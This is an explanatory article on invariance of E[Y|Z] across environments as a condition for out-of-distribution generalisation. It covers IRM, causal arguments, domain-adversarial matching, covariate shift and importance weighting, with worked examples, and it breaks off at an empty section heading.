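# Invariance of E[Y|Z] across environments as a condition for out-of-distribution generalisation

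## Why do predictors fail in new environments, and what could stay the same?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a predictor to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. Most machine learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, and with enough data, a predictor with low training error will also have low error on new examples. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents pose no special difficulty, but requests from ordinary users contain other words and looser constructions. These requests come from a different distribution, so low training error no longer guarantees that the system will translate them accurately.

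One family of proposals assumes that some relations in data hold in every environment and others only in some. If the expected label Y given a part or summary Z of the input X, written E[Y|Z], is the same in every environment, a predictor built on Z alone should keep working when other relations change.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The fitting went as intended, since background did predict the label in the training pictures and nothing in the training objective favours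 the animal's shape over the background.

The example of cows on beaches comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on photographs. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow". Beery and colleagues did not train a network on cows and camels, although later papers often say they did. Their own experiment used wildlife photographs from camera traps, which are fixed, motion-triggered cameras. A classifier trained at some locations in the American Southwest misidentified 19% of animal images at those locations and 41% at new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high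 at new locations. Scenery far from the animal therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations.

Predictors trained on medical images fail in the same way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of network that several groups had reported as accurate at finding COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In the usual training data, all positive images came from one source and all negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On X-rays from other hospitals, the network lost half of its predictive performance. It had relied partly on the small markers that show left and right on an X-ray. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of disease moved with them. They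 also warn that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, recur at the new hospitals, so a good score there does not prove that a model relies on signs of the disease.

The accuracy a model loses in a new environment varies greatly from case to case. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found a small median loss of about 0.03 in AUC at outside institutions. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one. But one model for neck fractures correctly cleared 94% of healthy patients at first and only 70% in an older population. The review covers six studies, too few for a general estimate. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested a large pretrained model of biological images at 546 camera traps.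 Without local training, the model exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 sites and scored between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

General-purpose models also have this problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected images whose context suggests a wrong answer, such as a person with an umbrella in sunshine when the question is about the weather. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly but only 50% of those on synthetic images with misleading context, where guessing would give 41%. On the original photographs, all fifteen models tested scored below chance. This result somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because the researchers chose the photographs from those that GPT-4o, one of the fifteen, had got wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026)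 still identifies objects that usually appear with certain backgrounds as a source of error.

### Environments, risk and representations

An *environment* e is a setting in which data arise, such as the country where photographs were taken or the hospital that kept the records. Each environment has its own joint distribution of input X and label Y. A predictor is fitted to data from *training environments* and has to work in other, *unseen environments*. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two examples. If the training data come from ten countries, the unseen environments are all other countries. If the training data are economic records divided into blocks of time, the unseen environments are future periods.

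The cow example, with invented numbers, can illustrate the other terms. Let Y be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, with equally many of each. In the first country, 80% of the cows stand on grass and 80% of the camels stand on sand. In the second country, both figures are 90%. The pictures are blurred, so the animal's outline indicates the correct species only 75% of the time, in either country and on either background.

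A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the true label. Here it is 1 for the wrong species and 0 for the right one. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there, Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)], where ℓ is the loss. The rule "grass means cow" has risk 0.20 in the first country and 0.10 in the second, while the rule "go by the outline" has risk 0.25 in both. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled data. With equally many pictures from each country, it selects the grass rule, which has an average loss of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the outline rule. No combination of the two cues has a lower average loss than the grass rule.

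In an unseen country where 90% of the cows stand on sand and 90% of the camels stand on grass, the grass rule has risk 0.90, while the outline rule still has risk 0.25. The *worst-case risk* of a predictor is its largest risk over all environments, including unseen ones. It is therefore 0.90 for the grass rule and 0.25 for the outline rule, which reverses their earlier ranking.

Worst-case risk is only one possible objective, and Arjovsky concedes that it has drawbacks. One very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences in the other environments. Arjovsky regards ERM as essentially the best available method if test environments are drawn at random from the same pool as the training environments, only average performance matters, and nothing more is known. The reasons to use another method are having few training environments, knowing something about how they relate,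 or caring about the bad cases.

The blur in the invented example matters because it lets the background add information that shape lacks. In sharp photographs, the animal's shape completely determines the label while the background only tends to agree with it, so with unlimited data ERM would rely on shape alone. Arjovsky makes this point about the original story and attributes the failure to limited data combined with networks that have more parameters than examples, which tend to pick up the background anyway. A predictor may therefore rely on background either because it adds information beyond shape or because it is easier to learn. Sufficient data with animals on both backgrounds fixes only the second problem.

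A *representation* Z = Φ(X) is the information a function Φ keeps from the input X for making a prediction, for instance the animal's outline without the colours around it. The *conditional expectation* E[Y|Z=z] is the average label among cases where Z = z. With labels 0 and 1, this is the proportion of 1s, here the share of cows. Among pictures with grass, that share is 0.8 in the first country, 0.9 in the second and 0.1 in the third, but among pictures with a cow-like outline it is 0.75 in all three. Background is a *spurious feature*, a part of the input whose relation to the label changes between environments.

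The *support* of a variable in an environment is the set of values that occur there with positive probability or density. If no training photograph shows snow, snow lies outside the training support, so the training data contain no average label for snowy photographs.

### Causes, effects and common causes

Why would one relation hold across countries while another shifts? The usual answer is causal, and it needs a little notation. A *structural equation* computes a variable from its direct causes and some random noise. The arrow in it works like an assignment in a computer program. A small example, simplified from Arjovsky and colleagues, has three lines:

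- X1 ← noise
- Y ← X1 + noise
- X2 ← Y + noise

The diagram X1 → Y → X2 shows the same information, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. X1 is a *cause* of the label Y, and X2 is an *effect* of it, also called an *anti-causal feature*. Both correlate with Y and help to predict it as long as nothing changes.

A new environment may replace some of these equations and leave the others alone. Arjovsky and colleagues mention an extreme case in which X2 is set to 1,000,000 whatever Y is. This doesn't affect Y, since X2 plays no part in producing it, but any prediction that puts weight on X2 becomes absurd. Changing the equation for X1 is harmless by comparison, because Y still equals X1 plus the same noise. More generally, if no environment alters the equation for Y and the noise in that equation is independent of the direct causes, the distribution of Y given its direct causes is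 the same in every environment. Bühlmann rightly calls the proof trivial, but deciding whether the premise holds is difficult.

A *confounder* is an unobserved common cause of two variables. In the diagram X ← H → Y, the hidden variable H makes X and Y move together although neither affects the other. The source of an image had roughly this role in the COVID-19 data. It determined the style of the left-right marker and, because of how researchers had assembled the data, whether the image was labelled positive. If the sources change, the marker no longer predicts the label.

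The direction of a causal arrow between input and label depends on how the label was produced, not on the type of data. When a person looks at a photograph and writes "cow", the photograph is a cause of the label. When the label is a biopsy result and the input is an X-ray of the same patient, the disease causes both, and no one derived the label from the image. Arjovsky and colleagues leave the general question open. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, one character repeats the view that recognising handwritten digits is anti-causal, because the writer had a digit in mind first. The other replies that most image classification imitates human annotators and is therefore causal.

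### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method can be guaranteed to work in new environments without some assumption about them. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for this. A training method outputs some classifier f with the answers 0 and 1. In an unseen environment where every input x has the label 1 − f(x), the classifier is always wrong, so its risk is 1. Such an environment can be constructed for any f, so every classifier has a worst-case risk of 1 unless something restricts which environments can occur. More training environments do not help, because the one where the classifier fails can always be among those still unseen.

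*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this situation to Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, according to which prior knowledge about the problem is indispensable. Which assumption to make remains an open question. Arjovsky describes the trade-off: assumptions that are too strong do not hold in real problems, and those that are too weak have no useful consequences.

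Some relation between variables could stay the same across environments, but data can only partly support this assumption. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, separate the claim that a relation is the same in all training environments, which a statistical test can check, from the claim that it will also hold in the test environment, which no training data can check. They believe that nothing substantial follows about new environments without an assumption like the second claim. Such an assumption can be false. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that apply different diagnostic criteria. The rule that produces the label then varies between hospitals, and even the true causes of the disease need not predict the recorded diagnosis in the same way everywhere.

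### Where the condition came from

In the 1940s, the economist Trygve Haavelmo observed that causal relations survive changes elsewhere in a system, a property economists discussed under the name "autonomy". *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) used this property to discover causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction, tests which subsets of the input variables have the same relation to the label in every environment, and accepts as causes only the variables that all such subsets share. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applied the idea to prediction in new tasks. They assumed that the label's distribution stays fixed given some subset of the inputs, whereas earlier work on covariate shift had assumed this for all inputs together. Selecting variables makes sense for gene activities but hardly for pixels, because no single pixel identifies a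 cow. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) then explicitly stated the underlying assumption that some representation Z exists for which E[Y|Z] is the same in all environments. Covariate shift is the special case in which Z can be the whole input, but with confounded or anti-causal features, Z must exclude some of the information in the input.

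## What does it mean for E[Y|Z] to stay fixed?

In the invented cow example, 75% of the animals with a cow-like outline were cows in every country. The invariance condition generalises this kind of constancy to any representation Z = Φ(X). Write Eᵉ for an average over the cases in environment e. The *invariance condition* holds for Z if, for any two environments a and b,

Eᵃ[Y | Z = z] = Eᵇ[Y | Z = z] for every z in the support of Z in both a and b.

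If E[Y|Z] stays fixed, a single function m(z) = Eᵉ[Y | Z = z] gives the average label at z in every environment e where z occurs. Ahuja and colleagues call m the *invariant map*. With more than two classes, Y is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per class, and m(z) is the list of class probabilities.

The condition constrains E[Y|Z] only at values of Z that occur in more than one environment. Suppose the cameras in the first country print a red dot on every picture and those in the second print a blue dot. A representation that keeps the dot and the background never takes the same value in both countries, so there are no two averages to compare. The condition then holds trivially, even though the relation between grass and the label differs between the countries. Ahuja and colleagues leave out the clause about support and require equality at every z, which assumes that every value can occur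 in every environment.

### One classifier that is optimal everywhere

Arjovsky and colleagues originally defined a representation Φ as invariant if a single classifier w, mapping Z to predictions, minimises the risk Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every environment e. For squared loss and cross-entropy, this is equivalent to the condition on E[Y|Z]. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof.

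The risk of w is an average, over the values z that occur, of the expected loss among cases with Z = z. Since w can be any function, its value at one z does not constrain its value at another. So w is optimal in an environment exactly when w(z) is the best single prediction at each z that occurs there (apart from a set of probability zero). For squared loss, the expected loss of predicting a number c at z is

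E[(c − Y)² | Z = z] = (c − E[Y | Z = z])² + Var(Y | Z = z).

The variance does not depend on c, so c = E[Y | Z = z] is the only best prediction. If the same w is optimal in environments a and b, then w(z) equals both averages at every shared z, so the averages are equal. Conversely, if the averages agree wherever the supports overlap, then m is well defined and optimal in every environment.

For cross-entropy, suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the classifier produces a score s, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−sY)). If p is the share of +1 labels at z, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to s is 1/(1 + exp(−s)) − p, which is zero only at s = log(p/(1 − p)). Because p = (1 + E[Y | Z = z])/2, each average label corresponds to exactly one best score, and the rest of the argument carries over. The exception is when all labels at z are the same. The expected loss then keeps falling as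 s goes to +∞ (if the labels are +1) or −∞ (if they are −1), so no best score exists. Kamath and colleagues handle this case by requiring that, for any margin ε > 0, some w comes within ε of the lowest possible risk in all environments.

The equivalence fails under absolute loss, |c − Y|. If c rises slightly, the loss increases for cases with labels below c and decreases for those with labels above it. The best c therefore has half of the cases on each side, which makes it the median, so a shared optimal classifier requires equal medians. With labels of +1 and −1, the median is the majority label, and matching it is a much weaker requirement than equal means. For example, a feature might agree with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. Copying the feature is optimal in both under absolute loss, although the average label at a feature value of +1 is 0.8 in the first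 and 0.6 in the second.

The proof also relies on w being unrestricted. If w has to be linear, the same w may be the best linear choice in every environment even when E[Y|Z] differs between them, which matters for practical training methods.

### The two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues study an example small enough to calculate by hand. It is an abstract version of an image task by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the shape of a handwritten digit is a stable cue and its red or green colour an unstable one. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The bit X1 stands for the shape and differs from Y 25% of the time in every environment. The bit X2 stands for the colour and differs from Y 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in an unseen environment. Given Y, X1 and X2 are independent.

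When X1 = 1, the label is +1 in 75% of cases and −1 in 25%, so E[Y | X1 = 1] = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, whatever X2 does. Adding X2 changes this. In the first environment, the probability that both bits are +1 and the label is too is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.3375. The probability that both bits are +1 and the label is −1 is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125. The average label is therefore (0.3375 − 0.0125)/(0.3375 + 0.0125), or about 0.93. The same calculation gives the other entries:

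| Average label | X2 wrong 10% of the time | X2 wrong 20% | X2 wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[Y given X1 = 1] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E[Y given X2 = 1] | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| E[Y given X1 = 1, X2 = 1] | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.50 |
| E[Y given X1 = 1, X2 = −1] | −0.50 | −0.14 | 0.93 |

ERM with squared loss, on equal amounts of data from the two training environments, learns the pooled averages. It predicts 0.89 when both bits are +1 and −0.31 when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, so the sign of its prediction always follows X2. Its mean squared error is 0.33 and 0.54 in the training environments but 1.97 in the unseen one, where it gets the sign wrong 90% of the time. The predictor 0.5·X1 has an error of 0.75 in all three, and always predicting 0 has an error of 1. (Kamath and colleagues define squared loss with a factor of one half, so their figures are half of these.)

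A representation of the two bits sorts the four possible inputs into groups, one for each value of Z. It satisfies the condition if no group's average label depends on the error rate of X2. Kamath and colleagues calculated the average label for all 15 possible groups and found that only five groups have an average that does not depend on this rate. Only three representations consist entirely of such groups: X1 itself, a constant, and the product X1·X2.

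The constant gives the same value for every input, so it carries no information. It still satisfies the condition, because the average label is E[Y] = 0 in every environment. The product indicates whether the two bits agree. It also satisfies the condition, because the average label is 0 both when they agree and when they disagree, so it too supports only the prediction 0. Invariance alone is therefore no reason to use a representation, and IRM looks for the one with the lowest training risk among those that satisfy the condition.

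Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) similarly say in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that a model that predicts at random is invariant by definition. But if Z is unrelated to the label, as a random or constant Z is, then E[Y|Z] equals the average label, E[Y], and stays fixed only if that average does. A constant Z would violate the condition if half of the animals were cows in one country and 90% in another.

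A representation that is "invariant" in this sense can still depend on the spurious feature, because the condition concerns only average labels. The product X1·X2 satisfies it even though its value flips whenever the colour flips. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which Φ(X) must stay the same when only a spurious factor changes, such as the lighting in a photograph. The product does not meet this definition, but the constant still does.

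### How much of the distribution has to stay fixed?

The condition fixes only the mean of Y given Z. In the causal model of Arjovsky and colleagues, where Y equals X1 plus noise, the variance of the noise may be 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The mean of Y given X1 is X1 in both, so X1 satisfies the condition, although predictions from it are less accurate in the second environment. Invariant causal prediction, an earlier method for discovering causes, would reject X1 because it compares the whole distribution of prediction errors. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise variance to change within a finite range because it does not affect the best prediction under squared loss.

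Ahuja and colleagues require both the mean and the variance of Y given Z to be equal across environments. The variance must also be the same for all values of z, so the invariant map has the same expected squared error everywhere.

A still stronger requirement is that the full distribution of Y given Z be the same. Ahuja and colleagues point out that Koyama and Yamaguchi assumed this in 2020 and obtained a result that covers more loss functions. For example, suppose Y is m(z) plus noise. In one environment the noise is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and in another it is +2 with probability 0.2 and −0.5 with probability 0.8. Both kinds of noise have mean 0 and variance 1, but the chance that Y exceeds m(z) by more than 1.5 is zero in the first environment and 20% in the second. This difference matters to someone planning for a flood, though not to someone who needs only the average.

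When the label has only two values, its mean determines the probability of each, so fixing E[Y|Z] fixes the whole distribution of Y given Z. Ahuja and colleagues also require the variance of Y given Z to be the same for all z, which remains a separate condition. With labels of +1 and −1, this variance is 1 − m(z)², which is 0.75 for both values of X1 in the two-bit example but would differ between values of Z in most problems.

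The risk can change even when the distribution of Y given Z is fixed, because some values of Z may allow better predictions than others and may become rarer. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two inputs that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label given either input alone is 0.3 times that input. Either input is therefore a valid Z, but no valid Z gives a prediction m(Z) that depends on both. The distribution of the first input is the same in every environment. The second input is 0 more often in some environments than in others, and a value of 0 gives no information about the label. If the second input is rarely 0 in the training environments, it looks like the better choice there. In the worst unseen environments it is almost always 0, and the predictor based on it is no better than always predicting 0.

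If the joint distribution of Y and Z had to be the same in every environment, the risk would be the same too. Kamath and colleagues consider this requirement too strict for some problems. For example, it cannot be met when label frequencies differ between environments.

### Matching Z, and matching Z given Y

Much work on learning "invariant representations" aims to keep something other than E[Y|Z] fixed. In *domain adaptation*, a learner has labelled data from a source environment but only unlabelled inputs from a target environment. Without target labels, it can compare the distribution of Z between the two environments but not E[Y|Z]. Many methods therefore train Φ until the distribution of Z is the same in both. Domain-adversarial networks do this by training a second network to identify the environment from Z, and training Φ to make that impossible. Other methods match the distribution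 of Z separately for each label, so that P(Z|Y) is the same in both environments.

The two-bit example separates these requirements. The entries in the table below refer to the three environments above:

| Representation Z | Same E[Y given Z]? | Same distribution of Z? | Same distribution of Z given Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | yes | yes |
| X1 | yes | yes | yes |
| X2 | no | yes | no |
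| X1·X2 | yes | no | no |
| Both bits | no | no | no |

The row for X2 shows the most serious problem with matching the distribution of Z. Half of the images are red and half green in every environment, so the distribution of colour matches exactly even though colour's relation to the label reverses. Matching the distribution of Z given Y does reject X2. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could in principle solve their coloured-digit task as well as IRM, because the label frequencies and the distribution of digit shapes happen to be the same in all environments. When label frequencies do not vary across environments, matching Z given Y implies the invariance condition, but the product X1·X2 shows that the converse does not hold.

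Bayes' rule explains how the three are related and why they come into conflict once frequencies change:

Pᵉ(Y = y | Z = z) = Pᵉ(Z = z | Y = y) · Pᵉ(Y = y) / Pᵉ(Z = z).

By Bayes' rule, the odds of Y = 1 against Y = −1 at a given z equal the ratio of P(z|Y = 1) to P(z|Y = −1), multiplied by the overall odds of the two labels. If the overall odds change while P(Z|Y) stays fixed, the odds at z change wherever z occurs with both labels, and so does E[Y|Z = z]. So when the overall odds change, P(Z|Y) and E[Y|Z] can't both stay fixed unless Z completely determines Y.

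Two modifications of the example illustrate this. First, let X1 be +1 in 90% of cases instead of 50%, and let the label still agree with it 75% of the time. The average label given X1 = 1 stays at 0.5, so the invariance condition holds. But the distribution of X1 given the label changes, since the share of +1 labels that come with X1 = 1 rises from 75% to 96%. Next, let the label be +1 in 90% of cases, and let X1 still disagree with it 25% of the time. The distribution of X1 given Y is unchanged, but the average label given X1 = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.93. Requiring the distribution of Z given Y to match across environments would wrongly discard X1 in the first case, and the invariance condition rejects it in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the first failure is typical when only the distribution of a discrete input changes and the labels are noisy. For almost every pair of input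 distributions, no informative Z then has a matching distribution given Y, even though the whole input satisfies the invariance condition.

Matching the distribution of Z itself has a known cost when label frequencies differ. A classifier on a matched Z predicts each label equally often in both environments, so it must get the frequencies wrong in at least one of them. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, turned this observation into a lower bound for two labels. Let d be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the distributions of Z, then

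source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(Z))².

The proof goes from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions, and finally to the target labels. Within each environment, the distance between the distributions of labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error. The distance between the two environments' prediction distributions is at most the distance between their distributions of Z. The triangle inequality combines these distances into the bound, which holds for any algorithm and any amount of data. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that if Z has the same distribution in both environments and the source error is zero, the target error must exceed half the squared distance between the label distributions.

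The bound is often loose. If +1 labels make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, it guarantees only that the total error is at least about 7%. Counting directly gives a much higher figure. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts +1 half of the time, so it must misclassify at least 40% of the target examples, which limits its accuracy there to 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same frequencies and give a ceiling of 20%, which appears to be a mistake, but their conclusion still holds with the corrected figure because ordinary training on the source alone could have done much better.

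Matching the distribution of Z across environments can break invariance even when label frequencies are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single number as input. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5, and target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct in both environments. If Φ adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 occupies the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. At each value of Z, any classifier is then wrong in exactly one environment, so its two error rates add up to 1. The original inputs satisfied the invariance condition trivially because their supports did not overlap, but matching made them overlap and violated the condition at every value of Z.

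Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In all four transfers they plot, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This agrees with the theory, but the decline alone does not prove that the difference in label frequencies caused it.

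*Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) expresses the target cross-entropy risk of the best source classifier on Z as an exact sum of three terms: its risk in the source, a term for the change in the distribution of Y given Z, and a term for the change in the distribution of Z. IRM addresses only the second term, and domain-adversarial training only the third. For Z = X2, with the colour wrong 10% of the time in the source and 90% in the target, the risk rises from 0.33 to 2.08, entirely because of the second term. The third term can also matter, as in the three-valued example above, but it is small if every value of Z nearly determines Y.

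The conflict between accuracy and matching is general. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) plots every representation by how much information it carries about the label and how much about the environment. The ideal representation would carry all the information about the label and none about the environment, which is impossible when label frequencies depend on the environment, because the label itself then carries information about the environment, and so does any Z that determines the label.

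The appropriate requirement depends on how the data arise. Wang and Veitch analyse environments that differ only in an unobserved common cause of the label Y and the spurious factors. If the label causes the input, as when an eye disease alters a photograph of the retina, the part of the input unaffected by spurious factors has a fixed distribution given Y. If that part instead consists of the label's causes, the distribution of Y given that part is fixed. In a third structure, where the common cause affects how people judge a text but not its relevant content, only the distribution of that content is fixed. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing a requirement that does not fit the causal structure may increase a model's dependence on spurious factors.

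## What if the whole input already satisfies the condition, as under covariate shift?

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the input variables, or covariates, X changes between environments, but the distribution of Y given X does not. A predictor can then safely use the whole input. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically, but where the same symptoms indicate the same disease. In the notation Z = Φ(X), Φ can be the identity function, which makes the invariant map m(x) = E[Y|X = x].

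The invariance condition is slightly weaker than covariate shift because it fixes only the mean of Y given X, although the two coincide when there are only two possible labels.

Under squared loss, the invariant map m is always the best predictor that uses only Z. Here Z is the whole input, so m is the best predictor in every environment, whatever the distribution of inputs.

Pooling the environments does no harm. The pooled average label at x is a weighted mean of the environments' averages at x, which all equal m(x). ERM with a flexible enough model therefore converges to m at every input that occurs in the training data. Ahuja and colleagues show that IRM converges to the same limit in this case and needs a similar amount of data.

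### Models that are too simple

This argument assumes that the model can represent m. Suppose Y = X² but the model can only be a straight line. Under squared loss, the best line has slope Cov(X, X²)/Var(X). For X uniform on [0,1], the covariance and variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. For X uniform on [1,2], the covariance is 1/4 and the variance is still 1/12, so the slope is 3.

The two lines are y = x − 1/6 and y = 3x − 13/6. Each has a mean squared error of about 0.006 on its own interval. On [1,2], the first line's error is 1.34, and at x = 2 it predicts 1.83 instead of 4. E[Y|X] is the same function on both intervals, but the model class is *misspecified*, meaning it does not contain m, and the best approximation to m depends on where the inputs lie.

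Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed the standard remedy, *importance weighting*. Let p_S and p_T be the densities of X in the source (training) and target environments. The target risk is the integral of the loss against p_T(x)·p(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) gives

E_T[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_S[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

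The average training loss, with each case weighted by w(x), is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target risk. The weights depend only on input densities, so estimating them requires target inputs but no target labels. One way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into density ratios.

The derivation assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both environments. If only the mean of Y given X is the same, the weighted squared loss differs from the target risk by an amount that does not depend on f. Weighting then still gives the right predictor, but the estimate of its accuracy may be wrong.

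### The price of weighting

The intervals [0,1] and [1,2] share only an endpoint, so weighting cannot help there. Suppose instead that 90% of the training inputs lie in [0,1] and 10% in [1,2], spread evenly within each interval, and that the target has the opposite proportions. The weights are 1/9 on [0,1] and 9 on [1,2], so 10% of the training cases carry 90% of the total weight, which makes the estimate vary a lot from sample to sample.

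*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) expresses the variance of the weights as the sum of p_T(x)²/p_S(x) over all x, minus 1. Here the variance is 7.1. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size scales the weights to average 1, then divides the number of cases by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight is the variance plus 1, or 8.1, so 1,000 weighted cases are worth about 123 unweighted ones.

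A compromise is to use w(x) raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 it is full weighting. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives weights of 1/3 and 3:

| Power λ | Slope of the line | Target error with unlimited data | Effective cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 0.260 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.089 | 360 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 0.063 | 123 |

Half the correction removes most of the avoidable error and keeps about three times as many effective cases as full weighting. The best power depends on the noise, the amount of data and the degree of misspecification, which are usually unknown. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) therefore combine linear models fitted with different powers instead of choosing one. They prove that if the linear model is misspecified, their average does as well as the best possible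 combination of these models as the amount of data grows. If the linear model is correct, a suitable penalty moves the average towards ordinary least squares.

### When is weighting needed?

If the model class contains m, weighting is often unnecessary and can be harmful. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models with a fixed number of parameters. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable, which amounts to least squares when the noise is normal. They prove that, given enough data, no method that uses the source data improves on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Its excess risk in the target is proportional to

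Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n,

where n is the number of training cases, Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the two environments. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and I_T measures how much errors in them matter in the target. A large shift can still be costly, but weighting does not reduce the cost. If the class does not contain m, Ge and colleagues show that unweighted training can converge to the wrong predictor while weighted training finds the best available one. Their guarantee for weighting requires an upper limit on the weights.

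*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) analyses kernel ridge regression, which ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves depending on its settings. As the data grow, the fitted function converges to the best approximation to m in its class, as judged on the weighted training inputs. If the class contains m, all weightings lead to m. The weights matter if the class doesn't contain m, which can happen even with a flexible class, for instance when it contains only smooth functions and m has a jump. Weighting may also help when the class contains m but data are limited. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Ma and colleagues (2023) that unweighted training is suboptimal for some kernel methods.

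Large neural networks come close to the well-specified case, which may explain why weighting often has little effect on them. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weights affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes of training examples.

Weights can also vary because of changes that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose ten inputs irrelevant to the label are independent and normal with variance 1, and the mean of each rises by one standard deviation in the target. The mean squared weight is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so by the same rule of thumb 22,000 training cases give an effective sample size of about one. Ignoring these inputs would make all the weights equal to 1.

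Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, exploit this by first learning a representation Z from the source labels and then computing the weights from Z alone. They assume *sufficiency*, meaning that Y is independent of X given Z, so the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label once Z is known. Under this and some smoothness assumptions, their upper bound on the excess risk shrinks at a rate that depends on the dimension of Z rather than X. For functions of smoothness 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound requires 128 times as much data if Z has 5 dimensions, but about 4 million times as much if the weights and predictor use 20 raw inputs. On six synthetic and real datasets, combining a learned representation with weighting gave the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

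Weighting adapts a predictor to one target whose inputs are available. The worst-case problem concerns environments not yet observed, so p_T is not available to compute the weights. A model flexible enough to learn m does not need to know the target, as long as the training data cover its inputs.

### Inputs that never occur in training

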